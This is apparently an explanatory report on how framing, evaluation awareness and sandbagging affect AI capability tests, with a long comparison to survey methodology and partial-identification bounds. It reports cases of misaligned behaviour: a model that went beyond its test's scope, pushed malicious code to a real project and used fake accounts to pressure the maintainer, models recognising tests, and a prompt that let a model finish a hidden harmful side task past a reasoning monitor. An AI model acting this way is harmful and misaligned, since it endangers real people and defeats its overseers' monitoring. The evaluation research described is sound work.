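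A later incident at UK AISI led to an experiment on this question. In July 2026, the institute gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

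During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas". If it attacked because it thought they were simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

### Correcting the context in a replay

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to test this explanation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary, so that the record doesn't become too long for the model to read. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue. Another AI system imitated the responses of websites and tools so that nothing reached the real internet.

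When the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about the situation, about four added facts were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run.

A direct order worked much better. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs, whereas it had attacked in every run without that section. The 95% confidence interval for the lower rate is about 3% to 31%, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The order was added to all 16 facts, so its effect without them is unknown. The researchers also note that limits on a task would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might give them more weight than in a summary of its own work. The false deployment statement that restored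 most of Llama's accuracy may also have worked as an instruction.

Mythos 5 did not comply less when it learned that the target was real. This matters for capability tests because evaluators might expect a model to refuse more in that situation, as models in the refusal experiments did on average when told that the situation was real. One possible reason for the difference is that those models received a harmful request at the start, while Mythos 5 was well into a long task and already planning the attack.

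Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

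Other models behaved similarly in the replay. Six of the seven compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. A model's answers may not reliably show whether it believed a pretext, since Mythos 5 could describe its situation correctly and still act as if the description made no difference.

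### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

The same researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was common. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. They also recorded how often each model's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main stated reason for not going through with an attack |
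|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
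| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so its score may reflect a lack of skill or opportunity more than restraint. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model usually recognised that the results were fabricated and the rate might not carry over to a real network. The attacks were outside the scope of its task either way.

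Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models could be better at recognising the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

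The measured rate of suspicion also depends heavily on how researchers look for it. When they asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time, more than 20 times as often as it had raised the idea unprompted. The question may have suggested the idea in some of these cases.

### Suspicion that models do not write down

Researchers can also look for suspicion in a model's internal activity. Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders, which are pairs of models trained together. The first describes the studied model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has captured some of the information in the activity.

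In a coding test that tempts Claude to take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases, although Claude never said it suspected a test. Anthropic found such signs on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, but in under 1% of ordinary conversations.

SWE-bench Verified is an ordinary capability test with nothing harmful in it, so models don't need a dramatic scenario to show signs of recognising a test. But comparing it with ordinary conversations doesn't isolate what they recognise. The benchmark contains only programming tasks, so some of the difference may come from the subject or format. Contamination may also contribute, because the benchmark is public and a model that saw its problems during training could both recognise them and remember the solutions. Its awareness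 and its score would then rise together without either causing the other.

The Mythos 5 system card describes a case in which a model recognised a test by its format. A helpful-only version of the model, working on a biosecurity task, wrote that the wording matched published studies and that the tags around the answer suggested an automated test. It gave this as part of its reason for helping. Recognising a test can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

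None of these figures measures how much evaluation awareness changes a capability score. That would require comparing the same model's results on the same problems with and without that awareness.

### Tests built from real sessions

Evaluators can make a test more convincing by building it from records of real use. Anthropic did this with sessions in which its own staff had used Claude Code, its programming tool, for ordinary work. Some tests began with the opening of a real session and then departed from it, and others reconstructed a situation from the session's contents. Anthropic compared these with two less realistic kinds of test. In one, an AI system invented the scenario, but Mythos 5 worked with real tools and ran real code. In the other, the AI system simulated everything, including users' messages and the results of commands.

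The tests based on real sessions produced the least evaluation awareness, though how close they came to real use depended on the measure. Anthropic first compared the model's activity with directions associated with being tested or observed. By this measure, the tests looked about the same as actual sessions, and an evaluator who used no other measure could have concluded that evaluation awareness was no longer a problem. But the autoencoder descriptions contained markedly more signs of awareness in the tests than in actual sessions, and Mythos 5, when asked, rated the tests as more likely to be artificial. The three measures agreed only weakly with one another.

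A model may suspect a test even when the material is realistic, if the situation itself is strange. Anthropic had another model rate each scenario for suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and every measure of awareness was higher for the more suspicious ones. One scenario rated as highly suspicious asked a purchasing assistant to obtain weapons-grade nuclear material. A model might also find such a request suspicious in real use, so its suspicion during the test might be realistic. Anthropic says it cannot check this because it has no comparable records of real high-stakes use.

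Dangerous-capability evaluations face the same difficulty, and replay works less well for the tasks that matter most to them. A company can replay thousands of ordinary coding sessions, but it will have few records of people getting serious help with a weapon.

Anthropic also tried to reduce Mythos 5's awareness of being tested directly, by suppressing directions in its internal activity while it worked through 200 scenarios. Suppressing one direction made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Anthropic interprets the extra misbehaviour as greater compliance with requests the model would otherwise have refused or answered cautiously, which suggests that evaluation awareness lowers a. But the evidence is weak, because two other directions related to testing had smaller and less consistent effects, and suppressing some unrelated directions changed misbehaviour by a similar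 amount.

### Signs of held-back ability in Mythos 5

Anthropic also searched for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from tests of AI research, biology and cybersecurity. Another Claude model graded them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a threshold. In two, the helpful-only version wrote that it did not intend to try very hard at a harmful part of the task. In six, it considered refusing but decided to do the work. In the ninth, a model declined to cheat on a benchmark.

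Even a model trained not to refuse can therefore show some reluctance. Anthropic thinks this probably had little effect on its results, partly because the reluctance did not seem to make the answers materially worse. But this search could miss a model that underperformed without writing about it, as the models in the auditing game did.

A separate experiment did find that the standard prompt hid some of Mythos 5's ability. The model had to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without making another AI system, which was monitoring it, suspicious. The model almost always failed when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task there, even though the prompt told it not to and warned that the monitor would see. The model succeeded 14.4% of the time when the monitor could see only its other output.

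An automated search then found an addition to the prompt that raised success under full monitoring from near zero to 9.2%. The addition made the model reason in a rigid template that left no room for discussing the side task. Further training on successful examples helped less and made the model decline the side task more often. The averages cover only 24 tasks, and most of the successes came from a few of them. Still, the gain came from a prompt that contained no role, story or false claim about the situation. That prompt raised s, not a, because Mythos 5 had already attempted the side task in nearly every run with the original prompt.

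## What survey research knows about wording and disguised questions

Survey researchers faced many of these problems long before anyone tested a language model. They ask people fixed questions, find that the answers change with the wording, and suspect that some people are holding back the truth. They have also checked several kinds of disguised question against records and known facts, and found that some methods that seemed to make people more honest had also confused them.

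### "Forbid" and "allow"

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide a sample in half and ask each half the same question in different words. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. An evaluator who compares a model's scores with and without a role runs a similar experiment.

In the best-known example, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy and another group whether it should "forbid" them. According to *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), 62% of the first group would not allow the speeches but only 46% of the second would forbid them, even though not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it.

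*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, an article on the same effect, gives Rugg's figures as 75% and 54%. Both these figures and the 62% and 46% can be right if about 17% of the first group and 15% of the second had no opinion and the article left them out, since 0.62/0.83 is 0.75 and 0.46/0.85 is 0.54. The gap is then 16 percentage points if researchers count people with no opinion and 21 if they don't. Benchmark scores similarly depend on how researchers count refusals.

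Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They found a larger effect than Rugg did, though its size varied between samples by more than chance would explain. Other attempts have been less consistent. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis of forbid/allow experiments in which the effect was large on average but varied so much that some studies would be expected to find the opposite.

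Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many split-ballot experiments in the 1970s, found that adding a single attractive word could also change answers. They asked some Americans whether an opponent of religion should be allowed to speak in their town, and others whether that person should be allowed "the freedom" to speak. Support was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect reappeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They conclude that the word has an effect only where people especially value freedom. With 11 countries, other national differences could also explain the pattern, but the American result clearly could not be assumed to hold elsewhere.

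Even a well-established wording effect may predict little about the next study. Kamoen and colleagues ran 12 split-ballot experiments in which people rated a text using 13 pairs of opposite words. For five of the pairs, people were generally more favourable when the question used the negative word. For example, they rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was rather than how personal. But the standard deviation between studies was larger than this effect, at 0.81 points. Similarly, in the experiments with roles on exam questions, the same kind of role helped one model and harmed another.

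### Four steps in answering a question

Survey researchers often explain such effects by dividing answering into steps. In *Background Papers*, written for a seminar of cognitive scientists and survey researchers, the psychologist Roger Tourangeau describes four: understanding the question, recalling relevant facts, making a judgement and reporting an answer. His example is a person asked about doctor visits in the past two weeks. The last column of the table shows how a frame might affect a language model at a similar step.

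| Step | How a person may go wrong | What a frame may do to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Takes "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the previous one | Makes the task harder to read, for example by encoding it |
| Recall | Remembers two similar visits as one | Hints at the relevant knowledge, as a role in "elastic collisions" does |
| Judgement | Misjudges whether a visit was recent enough to count | Changes what seems to count as success, as when a model treats a test as a puzzle |
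| Reporting | Leaves out an embarrassing visit, or invents one to please the interviewer | Leads the model to refuse, answer vaguely or choose a wrong answer on purpose |

The steps only roughly describe how people answer, since people sometimes choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. They describe models even less well, since models may not have separate stages of recall and judgement. Refusals also differ, because Tourangeau describes people who refuse instead of recalling the facts, whereas some of the cybersecurity models had already produced a working exploit before a refusal ended their work.

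Researchers disagree about which step the word "forbid" affects. Rugg thought it made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to *It Depends How You Ask*, a figure from a Macmillan textbook. If so, the wording changed how people understood or judged the issue, and the two groups were not reporting the same opinion.

Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, propose that the gap comes from how people report their opinions, and they support this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. People who don't care either way do not want to forbid the speeches or actively allow them, so they answer no to both questions. Rugg's figures fit this explanation. Among people with an opinion, 25% would allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them, which leaves 21% who could have said no to either question. The gap between the two wordings is also 21 percentage points,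 so it could arise without any change in people's opinions of the speeches.

In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) aimed to separate the two explanations. In her later article, *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, she concludes that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into yes and no. On this view, the two questions are equally valid.

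Wording can still affect people's judgement when they have to think further. In three experiments with 655 people, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found that people asked about forbidding something, such as barbecues in public parks, changed their attitudes more after reading arguments on both sides than people asked about allowing it. They also tended to be more even-handed in assessing arguments they disagreed with. The same word may therefore have its effect at different steps in a short question and a long task.

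Schwarz, in *Measurement*, raises the same problem when comparing the answers of younger and older people. A difference may reflect what they really think or do, how they answer questions, or an unknown mixture of both. The problem also arises when comparing a model's scores under different frames.

### Ways of getting people to admit things

People who understand a question and know the answer may still not want to give it. Survey researchers have developed several methods to get them to answer truthfully, and some of these resemble the frames used on models.

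The simplest way to encourage candid answers is to promise confidentiality. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality Assurances and Response*, reviewed experiments on such promises and found that they slightly improved responses to sensitive questions and made no significant difference otherwise. But in an earlier experiment, Singer and two colleagues found that elaborate promises made people less willing to take part, perhaps because the promises suggested there was something to fear. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar worry about telling a model that its conversation was not a test when it hadn't asked.

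Interviewers use indirect questions to ask people about others instead of themselves. An interviewer might ask what share of a person's colleagues inflate their expenses, on the theory that people who do it themselves will give a higher figure. Fisher (1993), in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*, found that such questions reduced the tendency to give flattering answers. But people may also answer the question literally. Someone who never inflates expenses may work with people who do, or may simply think badly of their colleagues, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the person inflates their own expenses.

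Vignettes are short invented cases that people judge, with details that vary at random. They resemble fictional frames, and researchers have compared at least one set with real behaviour. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret votes on individual applications for citizenship. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, asked Swiss people to decide on invented applicants. In the best design, which showed two applicants side by side, the effects of details such as country of origin were on average within about two percentage points of their effects in the real votes. Other designs matched the votes less closely. This is good evidence that invented cases can reveal how people weigh such details, but weaker evidence that a story makes people admit their own misconduct, which the study did not test.

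In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Half the sample gets a list of harmless statements and the other half gets the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.25, the researchers estimate that the sensitive statement is true of 15% of people. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of these estimates with the answers to direct questions. The difference was typically under 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some topics. List experiments are much less precise than direct questions, so in a sample of ordinary size the added noise can outweigh the reduction in bias.

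Randomised response protects people by adding chance to their answers. Suppose a person privately spins a pointer, which selects the statement "I have taken a bribe" with probability p and "I have never taken a bribe" otherwise. The person says only "true" or "false", so the interviewer cannot tell what the answer means. If the share of people who have taken a bribe is π, the expected share who say "true" is

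λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π),

and researchers can solve this for π:

π = (λ − (1 − p))/(2p − 1).

With p = 0.7 and 34% of people saying "true", the estimate is (0.34 − 0.30)/0.40, or 10%. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people, its standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for honest answers to a direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take nearly 16 times as many people.

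*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders et al., 2005) found that randomised response did better than conventional questions, but not by enough to make the answers reliable. In six studies that could check individual answers, an average of 38% were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods.

In 1971, Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced the bogus pipeline, a method in which researchers connect people to a fake machine and tell them it measures their true attitudes. Someone who expects the machine to expose a false answer has less reason to give one. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, pooled 31 studies and found that people reliably gave less flattering answers when connected to the machine. This is consistent with more honesty, but researchers usually couldn't check whether the new answers were true, because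 attitudes such as prejudice leave no official record.

### Why more admissions may not mean more truth

Researchers who use these methods seldom know the true answers, so they have often compared two methods and assumed that the one with more admissions was more accurate. This is known as the "more is better" assumption. It makes sense if people often falsely deny shoplifting but never falsely admit it. If some people do falsely admit it, the less accurate method can appear more accurate.

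Randomised response shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that a share r of people are confused or bored and say "true" or "false" at random, while everyone else follows the instructions honestly. The estimate becomes

(1 − r)π + r/2.

If 10% of people have taken a bribe and 10% of the sample answers at random, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 14%. That is 40% higher than the true share, even though nobody has answered more honestly. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, so they raise it whenever the true share is below 50%, as it is for most serious misconduct.

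In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) found this kind of error in the crosswise model, a popular version of the method. It pairs a sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the person's mother was born in January, and asks only whether the two answers are the same. They included questions about things that had happened to almost nobody in the sample, such as receiving a donated organ. The method still estimated that several percent of people had experienced them. Earlier researchers had missed the problem because they took higher estimates as a sign of more honest answers.

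A stricter test compares each person's answer with what they did. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had 6,505 people play online dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked them whether they had cheated. None of the versions of randomised response they tried was more accurate overall than a direct question. The crosswise model reduced false denials, but it also made more of the honest players look like cheats.

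List experiments can fail in the same way, because people miscount or don't read carefully. Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, used records of who had voted in elections in two countries. People lied about voting when asked directly, but they made so many careless errors in the list experiments that the direct questions were more accurate overall.

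Disguised questions sometimes work. After Mississippi's 2011 abortion referendum, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used several survey methods to ask people how they had voted, and compared the results with the official count. Their *Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016) reports that direct questions greatly underestimated the vote against the measure, and that indirect methods, including randomised response, came much closer. However, the study checked only totals, in which false admissions and false denials can cancel out, so it does not show that individual answers were accurate.

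Studies that check individual answers can also mislead if they sample the wrong people. Kent Marquis argues in *Background Papers* that some designs for checking surveys against records get the size of the error wrong, or even its direction. Suppose hospital records show that 100 of 1,000 people had a hospital stay. If 80 of them report it in a survey, and 20 of the other 900 report one by mistake, perhaps because they have the date wrong, the survey's total is exactly right. A study that interviewed only the 100 patients would miss the 20 false reports and conclude that the survey undercounts stays by a fifth.

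Many experiments on models have the same problem. A researcher who only counts how often a model complies with harmful requests will prefer the frame with the highest count, even if many of the answers are vague or wrong. Nikolić and colleagues added harmless questions with known answers, so they could see what the method did to those answers. Survey researchers make a similar check when they ask people about organ transplants they never had.

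### Effort and expectations in tests of people

Ability tests have correct answers, so people cannot fake knowing algebra. But people may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them, so a low score may reflect boredom.

*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) tested how effort affects scores on mathematics questions from PISA, the international comparison of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, the researchers told some students that they would earn money for correct answers. The students had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort. American students scored substantially higher with the payment, while students in Shanghai did not. The researchers estimate that the improvement would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in the 2012 mathematics ranking.

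The American students attempted more questions, particularly near the end, and correctly answered a larger share of the questions they attempted. In the notation used for models, both a and s rose. An evaluator who measured only the success rate on attempted questions would have missed part of the effect, and one who measured only refusals would have missed all of it.

The size of such effects is disputed. Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing*, pooled experiments on 2,008 people and found that rewards raised IQ scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 points. Bates and Gignac (2022), in *Effort Impacts IQ Test Scores in a Minor Way*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,201 adults. Across all three, payment raised scores by about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 points, but the effect was not statistically significant in any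 single experiment. The earlier studies often tested children, and the rewards differed, so both results could be right for the people tested. The newer experiments are the better guide to adults who have volunteered for a test.

Psychologists have also studied how people's beliefs about a test's purpose affect their performance. In 1995, Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson gave Black and white students at Stanford University difficult verbal questions. Black students did worse when the researchers described the questions as a measure of ability than when they described them as a study of problem-solving. Steele and Aronson attributed this to stereotype threat, the fear of confirming a stereotype about one's group. Because only the description changed, the experiment resembles telling a model that it is or is not being tested.

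Later evidence suggests that stereotype threat has a much smaller effect. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) tested 2,064 Dutch secondary-school students in a preregistered study and found no overall effect on girls' mathematics scores. Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019) pooled studies with conditions like those of real high-stakes tests and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations. They also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

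The history of research on stereotype threat is a reason for caution about striking results from a single way of describing a test to a model. The first experiments were small and the effect was plausible, so it took many years and much larger samples to find out that the effect was much smaller than it first appeared. Several experiments on threats and emotional appeals to models are at that same early stage.

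### Survey effects in language models

Researchers began to look for these effects in models when companies and social scientists started using models in place of survey respondents. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues made 2,578 pairs of questions from an American opinion survey. Some pairs differed in ways that change people's answers, such as using the word "forbid" or changing the order of the options. Others differed only in typing errors, which people mostly ignore.

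None of the nine models reacted like people across all five kinds of wording. All nine changed their answers significantly in response to typing errors. Models further trained on human feedback reacted less to the wordings that influence people but more to typing errors, whose effects were 81% larger on average than in models without that training. People are harder to sway when they are sure of their opinion, but the models showed no such pattern.

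The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the particular results are weak evidence about current ones. The team also tried GPT-4 but could rarely get it to choose an option, probably because of its safeguards. The control condition, which used typing errors, is still a useful lesson. Without it, a model that reacted to any change in the text might have seemed to share the human bias about the word "forbid".

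*Large Language Models Display Human-Like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (Salecha et al., 2024) found something closer to evaluation awareness. Models gave more flattering answers to a personality questionnaire when they received many of its questions at once, which made its purpose easier to recognise. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 human standard deviations. The effect remained when the researchers paraphrased the questions and changed their order. But a personality questionnaire has no correct answers for a model, so the shift does not show which set of answers was more accurate.

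Question order affects people's answers too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore beforehand. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each came first and 3 points when each came second.

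Human answers show a surprising regularity beneath these changes. Let q be the difference

q = P(the two answers differ, Clinton first) − P(the two answers differ, Gore first).

Probability theory does not require q to be zero, because different people answered in each order. Yet in this poll the two probabilities were 0.221 and 0.225, and an earlier study found that q was close to zero across 72 sets of survey data. Kang tested whether q is also close to zero for a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

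The attempt mostly exposed a measurement problem. Kang treated the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as if they were shares of a population, but the model put nearly all the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. When asked to answer as a survey respondent, it still did so for 7 of 8 pairs. With probabilities this lopsided, a small effect can disappear or look like a complete reversal. Several results also changed when Kang swapped the labels that stood for yes and no. This was one small model, but the warning applies to any test that treats a model's near-certainty under one wording as a stable belief.

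Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, ran an experiment that closely resembles indirect questioning. They gave 12 models a set of answers to a moral questionnaire and then asked about political issues. In one version, the moral answers were presented as the model's own. In another, they belonged to someone else, and the model had to predict that person's political answers. The average distance between the political positions of a supporter and an opponent of utilitarian views was 3.67 when the model answered for itself, 5.37 when it answered for another person, and 6.08 when it played a political strategist trying to win that person's vote.

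Yuan and colleagues suggest that the third-person question loosens constraints on the model. They may be right, but predicting a stranger's politics from a questionnaire is also a different task, and exaggerating the link between morals and politics may be a reasonable way to do it. For views based on moral duties, the distance shrank from 3.07 to 2.60 instead of growing. The larger shifts are no better evidence of a model's hidden opinions than a person's high estimate of how much colleagues cheat is evidence that the person cheats.

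The effect of leading wording is easier to see when questions have correct answers. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on problems from law, medicine and finance. In one problem, a customer wants to bring a small claim against a chain whose local branch has closed, and the model must identify the type of legal issue. The neutral question lists the options, while a leading question suggests one of them, such as "Is this a consumer question?" when the right answer is "courts".

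On multiple-choice questions, the models answered 55% to 62% correctly with neutral wording, 70% to 90% when the question leaned towards the right option, and 48% to 62% when it leaned towards a wrong one. Simply naming an option had less effect on larger models. Mistral 7B scored 87.9% when the question named the right answer and 27.5% when it named a wrong one, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.3% and 61.0%. Mistral 7B's 87.9% came mostly from agreeing with the question, not from knowing more law than the larger model.

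Kim and colleagues also counted how often a model answered every version of a problem correctly. On yes-or-no questions, no model did so for any problem. They interpret this as a failure of consistency rather than knowledge, but the standard is strict. Each problem had about 63 yes-or-no versions on average, so a model that got each one right 99% of the time, independently, would pass on only 53% of problems. The models' average accuracy was only 52% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%, so lack of knowledge must explain some of the failures. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the team tested no closed models.

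Standard statistical tests can also give false positives when researchers compare two prompts. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had models play shoppers of different ages, jobs and incomes, and asked whether they wanted to buy a product, using many paraphrases of each message. As a check, they compared one set of messages about sneakers with another set about the same sneakers. A sound test should show a difference about 5% of the time by chance, but in some set-ups two standard tests showed one more than 80% of the time.

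One model plays all the simulated shoppers, so a paraphrase that makes one shopper more interested tends to make the others more interested too. Fifty shoppers who read the same five paraphrases therefore provide much less evidence than fifty separate opinions would, but the standard tests treat each shopper as independent evidence.

Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats the paraphrase as the unit. For each pair of paraphrases j, they average the difference between the two messages over all the shoppers to get d_j. The overall result is

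T = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M)/M,

where M is the number of pairs. If the messages are really equivalent, each d_j is as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers therefore flip the signs at random many times and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as T. With five pairs there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and at least two of them match even the strongest result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. At least six pairs are necessary to reach the usual 5% threshold. For the same budget, adding paraphrases also detected real differences better than repeating the same ones did.

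The same reasoning applies to roles and pretexts. A test of one expert-role sentence on 2,000 questions can estimate the effect of that sentence very precisely, but the sentence is only one example of an expert role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found large drops with irrelevant names, which suggests that another sentence could easily give a different result.

### Where the comparison with surveys breaks down

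A survey researcher usually can't tell a true admission from a false one, but an evaluator can run the program a model writes and see whether it breaks into the server. If it does, the model has shown the capability, whatever story was in the prompt. For tasks like this, the "more is better" assumption is close to correct, and an evaluator can reasonably keep the best result from several frames.

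A higher score can come from a lucky guess, a leading question or a lenient grader, so evaluators have to rule these out before they count it as a discovery.

Survey researchers warn against assuming that the higher of two reported rates is more accurate, and the warning applies in full when there is no record to check the rates against. Mythos 5 identified its task as an alignment test far more often when researchers asked than it did unprompted, and no such record exists to show which rate is closer to the truth.

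Survey researchers split their sample between two wordings because someone who has just said whether speeches should be allowed will remember that answer when asked about forbidding them. A model can start afresh each time and answer both versions of every question thousands of times, so researchers can measure the effect of a wording on a single item, as Meincke and colleagues did with polite requests and orders. But thousands of answers from one model are still the answers of one respondent, and the effect may not hold for other models. Helm and Priebe found that even the direction of a preference could differ between models in the same family, much as the word "freedom" mattered in some countries and not in others.

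Finally, an attitude may have no single true value. If some people neither want to allow the speeches nor want to forbid them, then neither 62% nor 46% is the real share of Americans who opposed them in 1941, and reporting both figures is more informative than choosing one. By contrast, a model that succeeds under one wording has shown a capability even if it fails under another. Averaging over wordings is sensible for an opinion poll, but in a test for dangerous abilities it would hide the successes, which matter most.

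## How to bound what a test has missed

An evaluator who has counted a model's successes under several frames still has to estimate how much ability the test may have missed. This estimate is usually a range, and its width depends on the evaluator's assumptions.

In the opening example of 100 tasks, frame A is the plain wording and frame B is the story. The model attempts 40 tasks and solves 24 under A, and it attempts 90 and solves 45 under B.

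### Treating refusals as unknown results

Under frame A, the model solved 24 of the 100 tasks and declined 60. If it had attempted those 60, its success rate on the full set would have been between 0.24, if it failed them all, and 0.84, if it solved them all. The results under A don't rule out either extreme.

The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds for studies with missing data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by separating the outcomes that researchers can see from those they can't. Let θ be the share of tasks that the model would solve under a given frame if it attempted every one. Then

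θ = as + (1 − a)u,

where a is the attempt rate, s is the success rate on attempted tasks, and u is the unknown success rate on declined tasks. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, θ lies between as and as + (1 − a). The width of this range is 1 − a, the share of tasks that the model declined.

A larger test would not narrow the range. With 10,000 tasks and the same rates, the evaluator would know a and s more precisely but still know nothing about u. Economists call this problem partial identification, and Manski distinguishes it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

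Most published scores give only one point in the range. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that accuracy counts a declined question as wrong, while the hallucination rate counts it as right. In the example, accuracy is 0.24. The hallucination rate is 0.16, so counting declined tasks as right gives a score of 0.84. Accuracy on attempted tasks is 0.60, but this equals θ only if the model would have done just as well on the tasks it declined.

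Evaluators can add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows the range, instead of choosing a single estimate. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this approach for economic research. Each row below is based on a different assumption about the 60 declined tasks.

| Assumption | Range for θ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 to 0.84 |
| 20 of them were service errors that occurred at random | 0.30 to 0.80 |
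| The model would do no better on them than on the tasks it attempted | 0.24 to 0.60 |
| The model would do exactly as well on them | 0.60 |

The service-error row drops 20 tasks, leaving 80, of which the model solved 24 and declined 40. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies the same idea to a study of HIV in Malawi, where some results were missing only because of careless data collection. Evaluators can often do better by rerunning the tasks that hit service errors.

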